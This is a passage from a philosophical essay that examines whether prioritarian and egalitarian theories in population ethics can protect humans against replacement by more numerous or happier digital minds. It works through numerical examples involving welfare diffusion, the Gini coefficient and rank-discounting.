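Let the weighted value of a life be 20 times the square root of its well-being, so that a small gain at 100 counts the same as it would for a utilitarian and gains below 100 count for more. B is better than A, because Ben's gain of 33 points has a weighted value of 60 and Ana's loss of 36 points has a weighted value of only 40. B and C are equally good, since Carla takes Ben's place. C should therefore be better than A. But Ben exists only in A and Carla only in C, so the difference between his well-being and hers counts for only 33, while Ana's loss still counts for 40. The theory therefore ranks A above C.

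Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, offers a more general argument against treating Parfit's restriction as an escape. Francis accepts the restriction for the sake of argument and then shows that prioritarians are committed to welfare diffusion anyway, if they accept a few modest principles about adding people. The argument starts from three principles:

- **Strong Pigou-Dalton.** Moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement even if a very small amount is lost on the way.
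- **Mere Addition.** Adding lives worth living does not make the world worse. It need not make the world better, and the two outcomes may be incomparable.
- **Different-Number Egalitarian Dominance.** A smaller population is at least as good as a larger one if its members have equally good lives worth living, also exist in the larger population, are better off than everyone there, and have more well-being in total.

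The last principle rules out welfare diffusion. Francis proves that no ranking can satisfy all three, using levels of 50 and 100 and a small remainder. Here the remainder is 1:

| | Human | Digital mind | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | does not exist | 100 |
| Unequal | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Shared | 50 | 49 | 99 |

Shared is better than Unequal, because it transfers well-being to the worse-off mind with only a small loss. Alone is at least as good as Shared, because the human is better off than either mind in Shared and total well-being is higher. If "better than" is transitive, Alone is therefore better than Unequal. But Unequal only adds a life worth living to Alone, so by Mere Addition it cannot be worse.

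Francis shows that the contradiction does not depend on using only two individuals. It also arises if the dominance principle applies only to populations above some minimum size, however large. This matters because someone might reasonably think that ten billion good lives are better than one life with slightly more well-being than all of them together, and so reject the principle for very small populations.

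Prioritarians cannot give up the transfer principle, so they have to reject one of the others. Francis argues that they cannot reasonably reject Mere Addition. An egalitarian can say that the digital mind in Unequal makes the world worse because it is so much worse off than the human. But a prioritarian cares only about absolute levels of welfare, and at level 1 the digital mind has a life worth living. That leaves the dominance principle, and rejecting it means accepting that diffusion is sometimes no worse.

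Francis suggests that many prioritarians would think it better to raise two people's well-being from 1 to 20 than one person's from 20 to 100. Together with Mere Addition, this implies that thirty billion people at 20 are no worse than ten billion at 100, although their total well-being is 40 per cent lower. Francis finds this hard to believe.

In these examples, the original people still exist in the larger population, so the argument does not directly cover replacement. It extends to replacement if we also assume, as most prioritarians do, that the value of an outcome does not depend on who occupies each level of well-being. Replacing the ten billion humans who have dropped to 20 with ten billion digital minds at 20 would then leave the value of the outcome unchanged.

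### Do critical levels prevent diffusion?

On a critical-level view, adding a life that is barely worth living makes the world worse, so Mere Addition is false. Francis argues against this view from separability, which prioritarians generally accept. Suppose adding a digital mind at 50 sometimes makes the world worse. By separability, it always does. Now compare three outcomes: a human alone at −1, the same human with a digital mind at 50, and both of them at 1. The second is worse than the first, by assumption. The first is worse than the third, because it contains only a bad life and the third contains only good ones. So the second is worse than the third, and lifting the human from −1 to 1 matters more than the digital mind's loss of 49 points. The same reasoning works if −1 and 1 are replaced by levels as close to zero as we like, so sparing someone a pinprick could outweigh an enormous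 loss to someone else.

Critical-level prioritarians can reply that a world of good lives is not always better than a world of bad ones, since they think a huge number of lives below the critical level can be very bad. Francis therefore weakens the premise to one that even they should accept, that a world of excellent lives is better than one containing only bad lives. This implies that there is some level of well-being at which adding lives never makes the world worse, given separability and the assumption that a large enough benefit to a better-off person can outweigh a tiny one to somebody worse off.

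If that level is 100, diffusion returns higher up the scale. Francis compares a world with one person at 100 and another at 1,001 to a world with both at 500. Prioritarians will presumably prefer the equal outcome, although it has 101 fewer points of well-being. Adding the person at 100 to a world with only the person at 1,001 does not make it worse, so two people at 500 are no worse than one person at 1,001, who has more well-being than both of them together.

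Critical-level views therefore allow some diffusion, but they can still protect humans from less happy minds. Suppose each life contributes the square root of its well-being minus the square root of a critical level of 25. A human at 100 then contributes 5. A life's contribution per point of well-being is greatest at four times the critical level, which here is 100, so no group of minds with less total well-being than the human can outweigh her. In the design problem, the best level of well-being now stays above 100, however few resources upkeep requires. Three digital minds at 64 would still be better than the human, since together they contribute 9, but their total well-being is nearly twice hers. On this view, the main threat to humans comes from happier minds, and the critical level does not protect humans from them.

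### Could the scale of well-being be at fault?

Francis considers whether our intuitions about total well-being mean anything, since economists often measure well-being by people's preferences between gambles, and it is hard to have a view about sums of the resulting numbers. Francis answers that this doubt would undermine prioritarianism as well. If we have no grasp of how large benefits are, we have no reason to think that a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

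The problem also arises on a more familiar scale, where one point is one year of life at a fixed good quality. Under the square root, 11 lives of one good year each are then better than a single life of 100 good years. Something close to this might happen if companies ran digital minds briefly and then deleted them. It is hard to see why the world would be better if one long life were replaced by 11 short ones that total about a tenth as many years.

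Parfit had a different reason for setting the problem aside. He noted that nobody has a good theory of cases with infinite amounts of happiness and suffering, but this doesn't make us doubt theories about finite amounts. Perhaps puzzles about different populations shouldn't count against prioritarianism either. Francis replies that the comparison would help only if every theory had the same problem. Total utilitarianism extends to different populations without implying welfare diffusion, so the problem is evidence against prioritarianism in particular. This seems right, but it is only one consideration, since total utilitarianism has problems of its own.

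### Revised theories

In his paper on variable populations, Brown concludes that the simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable for such cases, but he proposes several revised forms that he considers more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the paper as a challenge to applying the theory to both positive and negative levels of well-being when populations vary. According to the entry, prioritarians can also adopt most of the devices that utilitarians have tried, including averages. Average prioritarianism protects humans from replacement by a crowd at well-being level 1, because the average weighted value would fall from 10 to 1. But Adler objects that it violates separability and can count adding miserable people as an improvement if everyone else is more miserable still.

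*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto 2024) avoids both conclusions by scoring a population as the sum of two quantities. The Sadistic Conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives. The first quantity is the sum of weighted well-being, passed through a function that can never exceed a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's well-being, which is the nth root of the product for n people and drops to zero if anyone is at or below zero. If the limit is 10, a population of minds with well-being of 1 can never score more than 11, however large it is, while a population of humans with well-being of 100 scores at least 100.

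This prevents larger numbers of less happy minds from replacing humans, but not much happier ones, since super-beneficiaries at 10,000 would score at least 10,000. It also violates separability, because the effect of adding a mind depends on how well off everyone else is. Adding one person at zero to a flourishing world reduces the geometric mean to zero, and improving the others' lives, however much, may not make up for it. Sakamoto proves that if a large enough improvement could always make up for it, one of the two unwelcome conclusions would return, given some weak assumptions about equality, efficiency and continuity.

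### Should prioritarians accept the conclusion?

Some philosophers think population ethics has tried too hard to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears (2021) reports a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas* by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, who agreed that an adequate theory need not avoid it. Some agreed because they think the conclusion is true, some because they think it would not matter much if it were, and others because they think it makes no sense. In the discussion of Spears's announcement, critics complained that the statement relied more on its signatories' standing than on new arguments. Others replied that the field had spent decades building theories around a single intuition, and that restating old arguments was a reasonable way to point this out.

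The statement is of only limited help to prioritarians. A total utilitarian who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can at least say that the larger population contains more well-being. A prioritarian who accepts diffusion has to prefer the larger population even when it contains less well-being and everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the smaller one.

Adler tentatively accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and offers a reason based on claims. If existing can be better for someone than not existing, each person in the larger population has a claim to that outcome. Each claim is small, but enough of them could outweigh the claims of a few people to have excellent lives. Adler is confident that the argument still works if none of the people with excellent lives would exist in the larger population, as would be the case if many digital minds replaced humans. The argument depends on the controversial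 premise that a mind that never exists has missed out on something. Even with that premise, it is hard to believe that 11 claims to one good year each outweigh one claim to a hundred good years.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Francis by late 2026, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 entry discusses the super-repugnant conclusion without citing the paper. Francis mentions several ways prioritarians could respond. They could deny that "better than" is transitive, or let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which others are available, but they might then accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started. They could treat priority as a principle about what we ought to do rather than about which outcomes are better. Or they could give priority only to those whose lives are not worth living, and otherwise add up well-being. For populations of good lives,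 this last theory is the same as total utilitarianism, so it would support replacing humans with super-beneficiaries for the original reason, that doing so increases total well-being.

Francis also thinks it is reasonable to respond by becoming an egalitarian. Egalitarians can reject Mere Addition, because adding someone with a life worth living can make the world more unequal. But they would have to reject the weaker version as well, and say that adding even people with very good lives can make the world worse if others are even better off.

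## Can equality protect humans without holding happier beings back?

Egalitarians can object to super-beneficiaries in a way that prioritarians cannot, because egalitarians think it is bad in itself for humans to be so much worse off than other beings. But this view implies that making super-beneficiaries worse off, or never creating them, would be better in one respect even if no human gained. Many people find this absurd, so egalitarians have to decide whether to accept it and, if they don't, how well their theory can still protect humans.

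### Levels and gaps

Prioritarians care only about each person's own level of well-being, whereas egalitarians care about the gaps between people. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, illustrates the prioritarian view with people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe, but not because other people live lower down. A prioritarian therefore gives a human at 100 the same priority whether she lives among other humans or among super-beneficiaries. An egalitarian thinks that her living among super-beneficiaries is bad in a way that her living among other humans is not.

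Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, treats equality as a part of fairness. It is unfair, and so bad, if someone is worse off than others through no fault or choice of her own, even if she is flourishing. Temkin imagines two daughters with wonderful lives, Andrea's slightly better than Becky's. Andrea finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk and Becky never does. If Temkin came across a bill, he would hide it under his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He thinks it matters more that Becky finds the money if everyone else is better off than the sisters than if everyone else is worse off, although her own life is the same in both cases. On this view, humans at 100 could have a complaint even though their lives are good.

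Temkin thinks that citizens who freely make sacrifices so that their descendants will be better off have no complaint about the resulting inequality. By the same reasoning, people who chose to create super-beneficiaries could not complain about being worse off than them. But most humans would probably have no say in that choice, and those born later would have none.

### Lowering the super-beneficiaries

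Suppose humans with a welfare level of 100 share the world with super-beneficiaries at 10,000, and a disaster lowers every super-beneficiary to 100 without helping any human. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that the disaster made the world better in one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In the usual example, half of the population is blind, and the same view implies that blinding the other half would be an improvement in one respect.

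Only pure egalitarians must say that the disaster was good overall, because they value nothing but equality. Pluralist egalitarians also value well-being, and Parfit divides them into two groups. Strong egalitarians think that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if the outcome is worse for nobody. They might judge the disaster good overall, or they might think that each super-beneficiary's loss of 9,900 points outweighs the gain in equality. Moderate egalitarians think that when greater equality benefits nobody, the lost well-being always matters more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, moderates accept Strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

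Moderate egalitarianism does not fully answer the objection. Parfit (2012) argues that we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better. Moderate egalitarians still hold that the disaster is better in one way, because it removes the gap.

Parfit defends moderates against the charge that they must think equality trivial. If inequality increases without making anyone worse off, the better-off must have gained, and a large increase in inequality requires large gains. Because the benefits and the inequality "roughly march in step", a moderate can hold that the benefits always outweigh the inequality in these cases and still give equality significant weight in others. In a footnote, Parfit mentions a possible exception suggested by Kagan, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. The total gain is then small, but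 the loss of equality may be great.

A lone super-beneficiary fits this description. Whether the exception is real depends on whom the worse-off compare themselves with, and Temkin distinguishes several possibilities in his work on inequality. The table gives the total complaints of a million humans at 100 when there are either one or a million super-beneficiaries at 10,000.

| | One super-beneficiary | One million super-beneficiaries |
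|---|---|---|
| Well-being lost by levelling down | 9,900 | 9.9 billion |
| Complaints, compared with the best-off individual | 9.9 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Complaints, compared with the average | about 9,900 | 4.95 billion |
| Complaints, compared with everyone better off | 9.9 billion | 9,900 trillion |

Suppose an egalitarian multiplies these complaints by some weight and subtracts the result from total well-being. If humans compare themselves with the best-off individual, any weight above one millionth makes it better overall to level down the lone super-beneficiary, but levelling down a million of them would require a weight above 1. Like the prioritarian functions that limit the value of a single life, this measure is much more effective against one super-beneficiary than against many.

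If humans compare themselves with the average, their complaints never exceed the well-being that levelling down would destroy, so an egalitarian can give complaints a weight of 1 and remain moderate. The last comparison counts a separate complaint for every pair of human and super-beneficiary. A moderate who uses it must give complaints a weight of at most one millionth if there are a million humans, and at most one eight-billionth if there are eight billion. Parfit thinks that the loss of equality in Kagan's case would not be great on either comparison, but for the last one this is true only if we average the gaps over the whole population instead of adding them up.

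### Creating beings who will be better off

Now suppose that the super-beneficiaries do not exist yet, and that their work would make every human better off:

| | Humans | New minds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | do not exist |
| Unequal | 120 | 10,000 |

Equality counts in favour of Alone, although every human is better off in Unequal. Temkin calls this the Raising Up Objection. He responds with a case in which the unfairness seems real. Some people stumble on rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else still dies. A child complains that it isn't fair that she has to die when Katie doesn't. Temkin thinks she is right, even if the berries made nobody's life worse. He does not conclude that it would be worse overall if some people had the berries, but he is glad not to face the decision.

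The berries go to people who already exist, whereas the new minds exist only if someone creates them. Strong Pareto, as the Stanford Encyclopedia defines it, compares outcomes with the same members, so it doesn't directly apply to Alone and Unequal. A moderate might therefore hope to oppose creating super-beneficiaries without ever favouring levelling down. A third outcome shows why this is difficult:

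| | Humans | New minds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | do not exist |
| Equal | 120 | 120 |
| Unequal | 120 | 10,000 |

Equal seems better than Alone because every human gains, the new minds have good lives, and neither outcome contains inequality. Moderates must also say that Unequal is better than Equal, because the new minds gain and nobody loses. If "better than" is transitive, Unequal is better than Alone. To avoid this conclusion, an egalitarian has to accept that levelling down is sometimes good overall, give up transitivity, or say that adding minds at 120 makes the world worse even when they are no better off than the humans and every human benefits. The last claim would need something like a very high critical level, which has nothing to do with equality.

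The argument also works if humans gain nothing. With humans at 100 in all three outcomes and the new minds at 100 in Equal, an egalitarian who thinks that adding equally happy minds is at least not bad must still prefer Unequal to Alone. (If new minds replace humans altogether, no gap remains for an egalitarian to object to.)

### Is declining to create a kind of levelling down?

Declining to create super-beneficiaries takes nothing from them, unlike lowering existing ones to 100. If humans would be at 100 either way, the refusal makes nobody who exists worse off. It has no victim comparable to the person who is blinded, so it lacks much of the horror of the usual examples.

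But refusing to create happier beings also benefits nobody. Parfit asks whether it would be better for him if better-off people, of whom he knows nothing, "had never existed, or were as badly off as me". He answers no to both. So if the objection to levelling down is that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, it applies equally to this refusal.

Whether anyone loses by the refusal depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* describes the Narrow Telic Principle, on which the existence of more people with worthwhile lives could not be in itself better. On that principle, the uncreated minds lose nothing. If existence can be a benefit, though, they miss out on 10,000 points each, and the refusal starts to look like levelling down. In the example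 where humans could have risen to 120, the refusal is worse for existing people on either view.

### Does the objection rest on a false principle?

Temkin thinks the Levelling Down Objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan. The Slogan holds that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for someone in some respect, and likewise for better. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the Slogan is false, partly on the basis of Parfit's non-identity problem.

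The choice between conserving and exploiting the environment raised this problem earlier. In Temkin's version, a generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them, so that their children will be much better off. Waiting seems better, although it leaves the parents slightly worse off. But if they wait, they will have different children, so having children now is worse for no one, and according to the Slogan it cannot be worse in any respect.

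Defenders of the objection can replace the Slogan with a wide person-affecting principle, as Holtug does. On a wide principle, we compare how well or badly each outcome affects the people who would exist in it, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Waiting is then better because the children born after waiting would benefit more than the children born otherwise. Levelling down still improves nothing, since it benefits nobody. Temkin concedes that the wide principle solves the non-identity problem.

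However, a principle that favours the happier of two different sets of children also favours minds at a welfare level of 10,000 over humans at 100. Someone who uses this principle to reject levelling down therefore gives up the narrower person-affecting view that might have blocked replacement.

Temkin puts more weight on another objection, that neither principle leaves room for desert. Suppose that in an afterlife mass murderers fare better than saints. Many people think this is bad even if the saints are no worse off than they would otherwise be. The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that suffering an injustice is itself bad for the saints. Temkin answers with a world that contains only sinners, all of whom fare better than saints deserve to. If this is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome denies that it is unjust, since he thinks desert concerns only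 how people fare relative to one another. Temkin points out that we also think a punishment can be too harsh or too lenient in itself.

Egalitarians could also use a reply like Broome's to argue that if unfair inequality is bad for humans, lowering the super-beneficiaries benefits humans and isn't really levelling down. This reply gives no reason to prefer Alone if the well-being figures include everything that is good or bad for someone, because the figures then already count the harm of unfairness, and humans at 120 are still better off than humans at 100.

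In *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, Doran (2001) answers Temkin by basing the objection on a different position, which distinguishes between kinds of ideal that are not person-affecting. Ramsay instead defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all fit it but equality of outcome cannot. Roger Crisp, another critic of egalitarianism, makes an exception for desert and restricts his principle to choices that affect neither the number nor the identities of future people. Temkin thinks it arbitrary to allow desert but not fairness. The second restriction matters more for super-beneficiaries, because it means Crisp's principle does not apply to the choice of whether to create them.

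Prioritarians are also in a weak position to invoke a person-affecting principle. Temkin, crediting Persson, points out that prioritarians think raising a human from 100 to 200 improves the world more than raising a super-beneficiary from 10,000 to 10,100. Since each recipient gains the same amount, the extra improvement is not an extra benefit to anyone.

Temkin seems right that the Slogan cannot support the objection. But we don't need a general theory to find it incredible that blinding people improves anything. Parfit rejects retribution, but he thinks the person-affecting claim is weaker than the objection itself and cannot strengthen it. He considers the objection forceful but not decisive. The objection has less force against declining to create someone, since we react to the standard cases partly because of what the victims lose.

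### Equality only when it helps someone

Some egalitarians avoid the objection by holding that equality matters only when it benefits the worse-off. Parfit discusses this as a view about what we ought to do. On this view, the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. Humans at 100 could then demand a larger share from existing super-beneficiaries, but they would have no egalitarian objection to the creation of new ones, because preventing it would not raise anyone's welfare.

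As a theory of which outcomes are better, this view has a strange discontinuity. Suppose one human is at 100 and one super-beneficiary is at 10,000. Lowering the super-beneficiary to 100 is not an improvement in any respect. But if both end up at 101, equality counts in full because the human has gained a point, and it might outweigh the super-beneficiary's loss of 9,899, making the change an improvement overall. An egalitarian can remove this jump by making the value of equality proportional to how much the worse-off gain. But equality then adds little when humans gain little, which is when they would most need protection against minds that use resources far more efficiently.

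### Agar's argument against creating them

Humans might have a different reason not to create super-beneficiaries, because the existence of such beings would put humans at risk. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2012) argues that "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary persons, are possible, and that we should avoid actions that risk creating them. He worries that post-persons could be justified in sacrificing ordinary people's interests, even their lives, to benefit themselves. Shulman and Bostrom apply the argument to super-beneficiaries, whose claims come from how much they can gain rather than from their moral status.

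Agar's argument depends very little on equality. Suppose we could guarantee every human a well-being of 120 if super-beneficiaries existed. The gap would be as large as before, so an egalitarian would still object, but humans would no longer be at risk. Conversely, a billion new minds at 100 could threaten humans' share of resources without being better off than anyone, and Agar's reasoning applies more naturally to this case.

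Valuing equality can even weaken Agar's argument. Egalitarians think that, other things being equal, humans have the stronger claim to a benefit of a given size because they are worse off. Super-beneficiaries have the stronger claim overall only if the amount they can gain or a higher moral status outweighs this. Agar's argument is therefore most worrying for someone who cares about existing humans but expects resources to go wherever they do the most good.

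Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but denies that creating them must be wrong. If the harm to humans is merely outweighed by benefits to happier beings, egalitarians can object that the worse-off lose so that the better-off can gain. If humans are compensated enough to end up no worse off, only strong egalitarians can still object on balance.

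### What moderate egalitarians can still protect

Moderates can oppose gains to super-beneficiaries that come at humans' expense. Parfit compares an outcome in which everyone is at 100 with one in which half the population is at 70 and half is at 200. In the second outcome, the better-off gain more than three times what the worse-off lose, but a moderate can still prefer the equal outcome.

How much this protects humans depends on the measure of inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a family of rankings that give each individual a weight according to rank, with the heaviest weight for the worst-off. In one version, the best-off individual's well-being has a weight of 1, the next 3, the next 5, and so on. Every weight is positive, so levelling down is never good overall. If humans are worse off than super-beneficiaries, and there are n super-beneficiaries per human, a point of well-being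 for each human counts on average

2 + 1/n

times as much as a point for each super-beneficiary. With one super-beneficiary per thousand humans, the human's point counts 1,002 times as much. With one per human it counts three times as much, and with a thousand per human barely more than twice. The size of the gap makes no difference.

This is worse for humans than prioritarianism, under which a human's priority over each digital mind depends on how well off each is, not on how many digital minds there are. If super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources, and well-being is proportional to resources, the rank-weighted theory implies that they should get all the resources once there is more than about one super-beneficiary for every 998 humans.

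Egalitarians can choose a measure of inequality that is more sensitive to large gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a theorem that any prioritarian ranking of a fixed population can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian could therefore give humans the same share as a prioritarian with γ = 2, which was about 3 per cent of resources with 1,000 digital minds per human. The justification would be the unfairness of the gap instead of humans' low level, but the share would shrink just as quickly as the prioritarian's when the minds multiplied. Moderate egalitarians can match the protection that prioritarians give humans when resources are scarce, but they cannot use equality to rule out creating super-beneficiaries who would leave humans no worse off.

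## Would a theory that values equality prefer a world without humans?

Egalitarians who regret the gap between humans and super-beneficiaries could favor closing it by giving humans more, making the super-beneficiaries worse off, or never creating them. The gap would also disappear if no more humans were born. A world of only digital minds, all equally happy, is perfectly equal. A theory that values equality could therefore rank it above a world with the same minds plus some humans, even if the humans would have good lives and harm nobody.

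### An example with the Gini coefficient

Suppose we score outcomes by multiplying total well-being by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics. To find G, we take the average gap in well-being between two randomly picked members of the population, allowing the same member to be picked twice, and divide it by twice the average well-being. G is 0 when everyone is equally well off and close to 1 when one member of a large population has all the well-being.

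Now compare 500 digital minds at 10,000 with the same 500 minds living alongside 50 humans at 100:

| | Minds alone | Minds and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 5,000,000 | 5,005,000 |
| Average gap | 0 | 1,636 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.09 |
| Total × (1 − G) | 5,000,000 | 4,555,000 |
| Sum of square roots | 50,000 | 50,500 |

The humans add 5,000 points of well-being, but the inequality subtracts 450,000, so their existence lowers the score. Under square-root prioritarianism, their existence raises the score, because each human adds 10 no matter how well off anyone else is.

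In this example, the humans would raise the Gini score only if each had a well-being of more than about 4,760. If the minds vastly outnumber the humans, this threshold is close to half the minds' well-being, so it rises as the minds become happier. Humans with a well-being of 100 would raise the score only if they outnumbered the minds by more than 98 to 1.

This result is about who comes to exist, and it gives no reason to kill anyone. If we measure well-being over whole lives, a human is left out of the comparison only if she is never born, so one who dies early still counts. Killing her lowers her lifetime total and widens the gap between her and the minds.

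### Equality during a gradual replacement

In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, Arrhenius (2013) discusses Temkin's Sequence, a series of populations of a thousand people each. The first has 999 better-off people and one worse-off person, and each later population has one more worse-off person, until only one better-off person remains. On Temkin's theory, which adds up the complaints of the worse-off, inequality gets worse until the middle of the Sequence and then improves.

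The Sequence, read backwards, describes humans being replaced one for one by happier minds. When there is one happier mind and 999 humans, there are 999 unequal pairs. The number rises to 250,000 at the halfway point and falls back to 999 when one human remains. Equality therefore counts against the first half of the replacement and in favour of the second.

The Gini score shows the same pattern with Hong's numbers, in which ten minds at 10,000 replace each of 100 humans. A total utilitarian counts every swap as a gain of 99,900. On the Gini score, the first swap gains only about 10,000, but the last gains about 110,000, which is more than the utilitarian gain. Removing the last human without adding any minds would account for nearly 10,000 of that. Every swap raises the score, so this theory never opposes replacing humans, and it favours replacing the last one most strongly.

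### Does it depend on the measure?

The Gini coefficient is only one measure of inequality, and measures that rank outcomes the same way for a fixed population can rank them differently when its size changes. Arrhenius compares the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people with the average gap per pair. Both are zero for the minds alone and positive once the humans are added, so on either measure the humans' existence makes things worse with respect to equality. But adding more minds alongside the humans can raise the sum while lowering the average. With 50 humans, going from 500 minds to 5,000 raises the sum tenfold, while the average gap per pair falls from about 1,640 to 190. The Gini coefficient also falls, from 0.09 to 0.01, although no human is any closer to the minds' level.

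Arrhenius thinks there is something right about measures on which a population's equality improves when equally well-off people are added. Suppose one person has a welfare level of 10 and another has 20, and then 998 more people at 20 join them. The result seems close to perfect equality. The number of unequal pairs has risen from one to 999, but there are now also 498,501 equal pairs. He proposes Positive Egalitarianism, on which equality between two people is good in itself, just as inequality is bad.

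This does not help the humans in the example. They form 1,225 equal pairs with one another and 25,000 unequal pairs with the minds, so their existence is good for equality only if an equal pair matters more than 20 times as much as a pair with a gap of 9,900. Positive Egalitarianism can even give an egalitarian reason to replace humans. A hundred humans form 4,950 equal pairs, whereas the thousand minds that replace them form 499,500. Arrhenius accepts that the larger of two perfectly equal populations is better by egalitarian standards, though he allows that additional equal pairs might add less and less value.

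An egalitarian could avoid this by valuing equality only between people who will exist whatever we choose. Creating a thousand equal minds would then not count as a gain in equality. But the unequal pairs would still count against creating humans, unless the egalitarian also discounts inequality that arises only because someone new exists.

Real digital minds would probably not be exactly equal, and if inequality is measured by summing the gaps between individuals, even tiny gaps can add up to a lot. If half of a population of about 31,500 minds is at 10,000 and the other half at 10,001, the gaps add up to about as much as those between the 50 humans and the 500 minds. Temkin noticed that his own theory has a similar implication, which he called the Repellant Conclusion: for any world with extreme inequality, there is a larger world with tiny gaps whose inequality is worse, even if everyone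 in it is better off. Arrhenius suggests treating very small differences as rough equality, which could be neutral or even good. This is plausible, but it removes the only respect in which an egalitarian might have considered a large population of nearly identical minds worse than a small population of humans and minds.

### Weighting people by rank

The rank-weighted theory described earlier gives the best-off individual a weight of 1, the next 3, the next 5, and so on. If we divide the weighted sum by the size of the population, we get the Gini score, and the humans' existence lowers it from 5,000,000 to 4,555,000. If we don't divide, their existence raises the sum from 2.5 billion to about 2.505 billion. Dividing doesn't change any ranking when the population is fixed, so we can't use our judgements about how to share resources among existing people to choose between the two versions.

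Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, developed a rank-weighted theory for populations of different sizes. Leaving out some refinements, we rank people from worst-off to best-off, multiply their well-being by β, β², β³ and so on, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and add up the results to get the population's value. Because the weights shrink towards zero, adding more lives at the same level cannot raise the sum above a fixed limit, so the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

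It is much harsher on the humans than the Gini score is. When they join the minds, they take the 50 heaviest weights and push every mind 50 places up the line, where its well-being counts for less. With β = 0.99, the value falls from about 983,000 to 599,000. In general, adding humans at level h to n minds at level H is an improvement only if

h > H(1 − βⁿ)

With 500 minds and β = 0.99, the humans' well-being would have to be above 9,934. As the number of minds grows, the required level approaches the minds' own level. The humans at 100 would count as an improvement only if β were above about 0.99998, which brings the theory close to simply adding up well-being.

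Rank-discounting also favours giant minds because it limits how much value additional people can add. With β = 0.99, one mind with welfare slightly above 10,000 is better than any number of humans with welfare of 100. In *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, Asheim and Zuber call a preference for very small, very happy populations the "reversed repugnant conclusion". They offer rank-discounting as a way to avoid both this and the original repugnant conclusion, but how well it avoids particular cases depends on β.

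### Is it unfair that some people exist and are worse off?

An egalitarian can respond that all these formulas fail to capture why equality matters. If inequality is bad because it gives someone a complaint, then preventing that person's birth does not answer the complaint. A human at 100 might object that super-beneficiaries receive too much, but she would hardly agree that the solution was for her never to have lived. Temkin, however, treats unfairness as a bad feature of outcomes, and if more complaints make an outcome worse, it is hard to see why their absence would not make it better. To resist this conclusion, an egalitarian needs to say which inequalities count.

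Perhaps inequality matters only between individuals who interact. If the 50 humans and 500 minds lived on separate planets and knew nothing of each other, neither planet would contain any inequality, and the two scores would add up to 5,005,000. The humans' existence would then be good. But living together would lower the total by 450,000 points, so the theory would imply that humans and minds should be kept apart even if contact harmed neither. Segregation is an odd thing for egalitarians to favour, although they could reply that contact usually brings benefits that outweigh the inequality.

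Egalitarians could also reply that inequality isn't bad when it results only from adding people with good lives who affect nobody else, as Parfit held in *Reasons and Persons*. This blocks the objection to the humans' existence, but it also implies that the inequality isn't bad if super-beneficiaries are added and leave humans unaffected. Egalitarians who defend humans this way therefore have to give up their objection to creating such super-beneficiaries.

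The reply also makes the theory's rankings circular. Consider a third outcome, in which everyone has the same well-being:

| | Humans | Minds | Total × (1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds alone | do not exist | 500 at 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Mixed | 50 at 100 | 500 at 10,000 | 4,555,000 |
| Level | 50 at 9,000 | 500 at 9,000 | 4,950,000 |

If the added humans create no objectionable inequality, Mixed is better than Minds alone, because it contains 5,000 more points. Level is better than Mixed, because it is far more equal and its total is only slightly lower. Minds alone is better than Level, because both are perfectly equal and Minds alone has the higher total. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others.

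Rendall (2012), in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that adding people with worse lives can make the world worse without inequality being bad in itself. He imagines a man, Robinson, who has a good life alone. A million sweatshop workers then join him, with lives barely worth living. If Robinson also went to work in the sweatshop, everyone could have heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks this would be better than leaving the workers as they are, since a million people would gain, but worse than if Robinson had lived alone. He concludes that adding the workers made the world worse, because the resulting inequality makes it better to move to an outcome that is worse than the original.

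Rendall's account is more favorable to the humans than the Gini score, because it counts their existence as bad only if sharing with them would be an improvement. If the minds get far more well-being than humans from each unit of resources, Level may be impossible to achieve, and any possible sharing might do too little good to be worthwhile. The inequality would then be harmless. His account gives a stronger reason not to add huge numbers of barely happy digital minds to a world of humans, since the minds' combined claims could require us to give up our good lives. Agar has a similar worry about super-beneficiaries.

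Even if one of these replies succeeds, it shows only that it is good for humans to exist in addition to the minds. The original problem remains when humans and minds compete for the same resources. The resources for the 50 humans could support 500 more minds, which would add five million points of well-being instead of 5,000 and create no inequality.

### What happens in a large universe?

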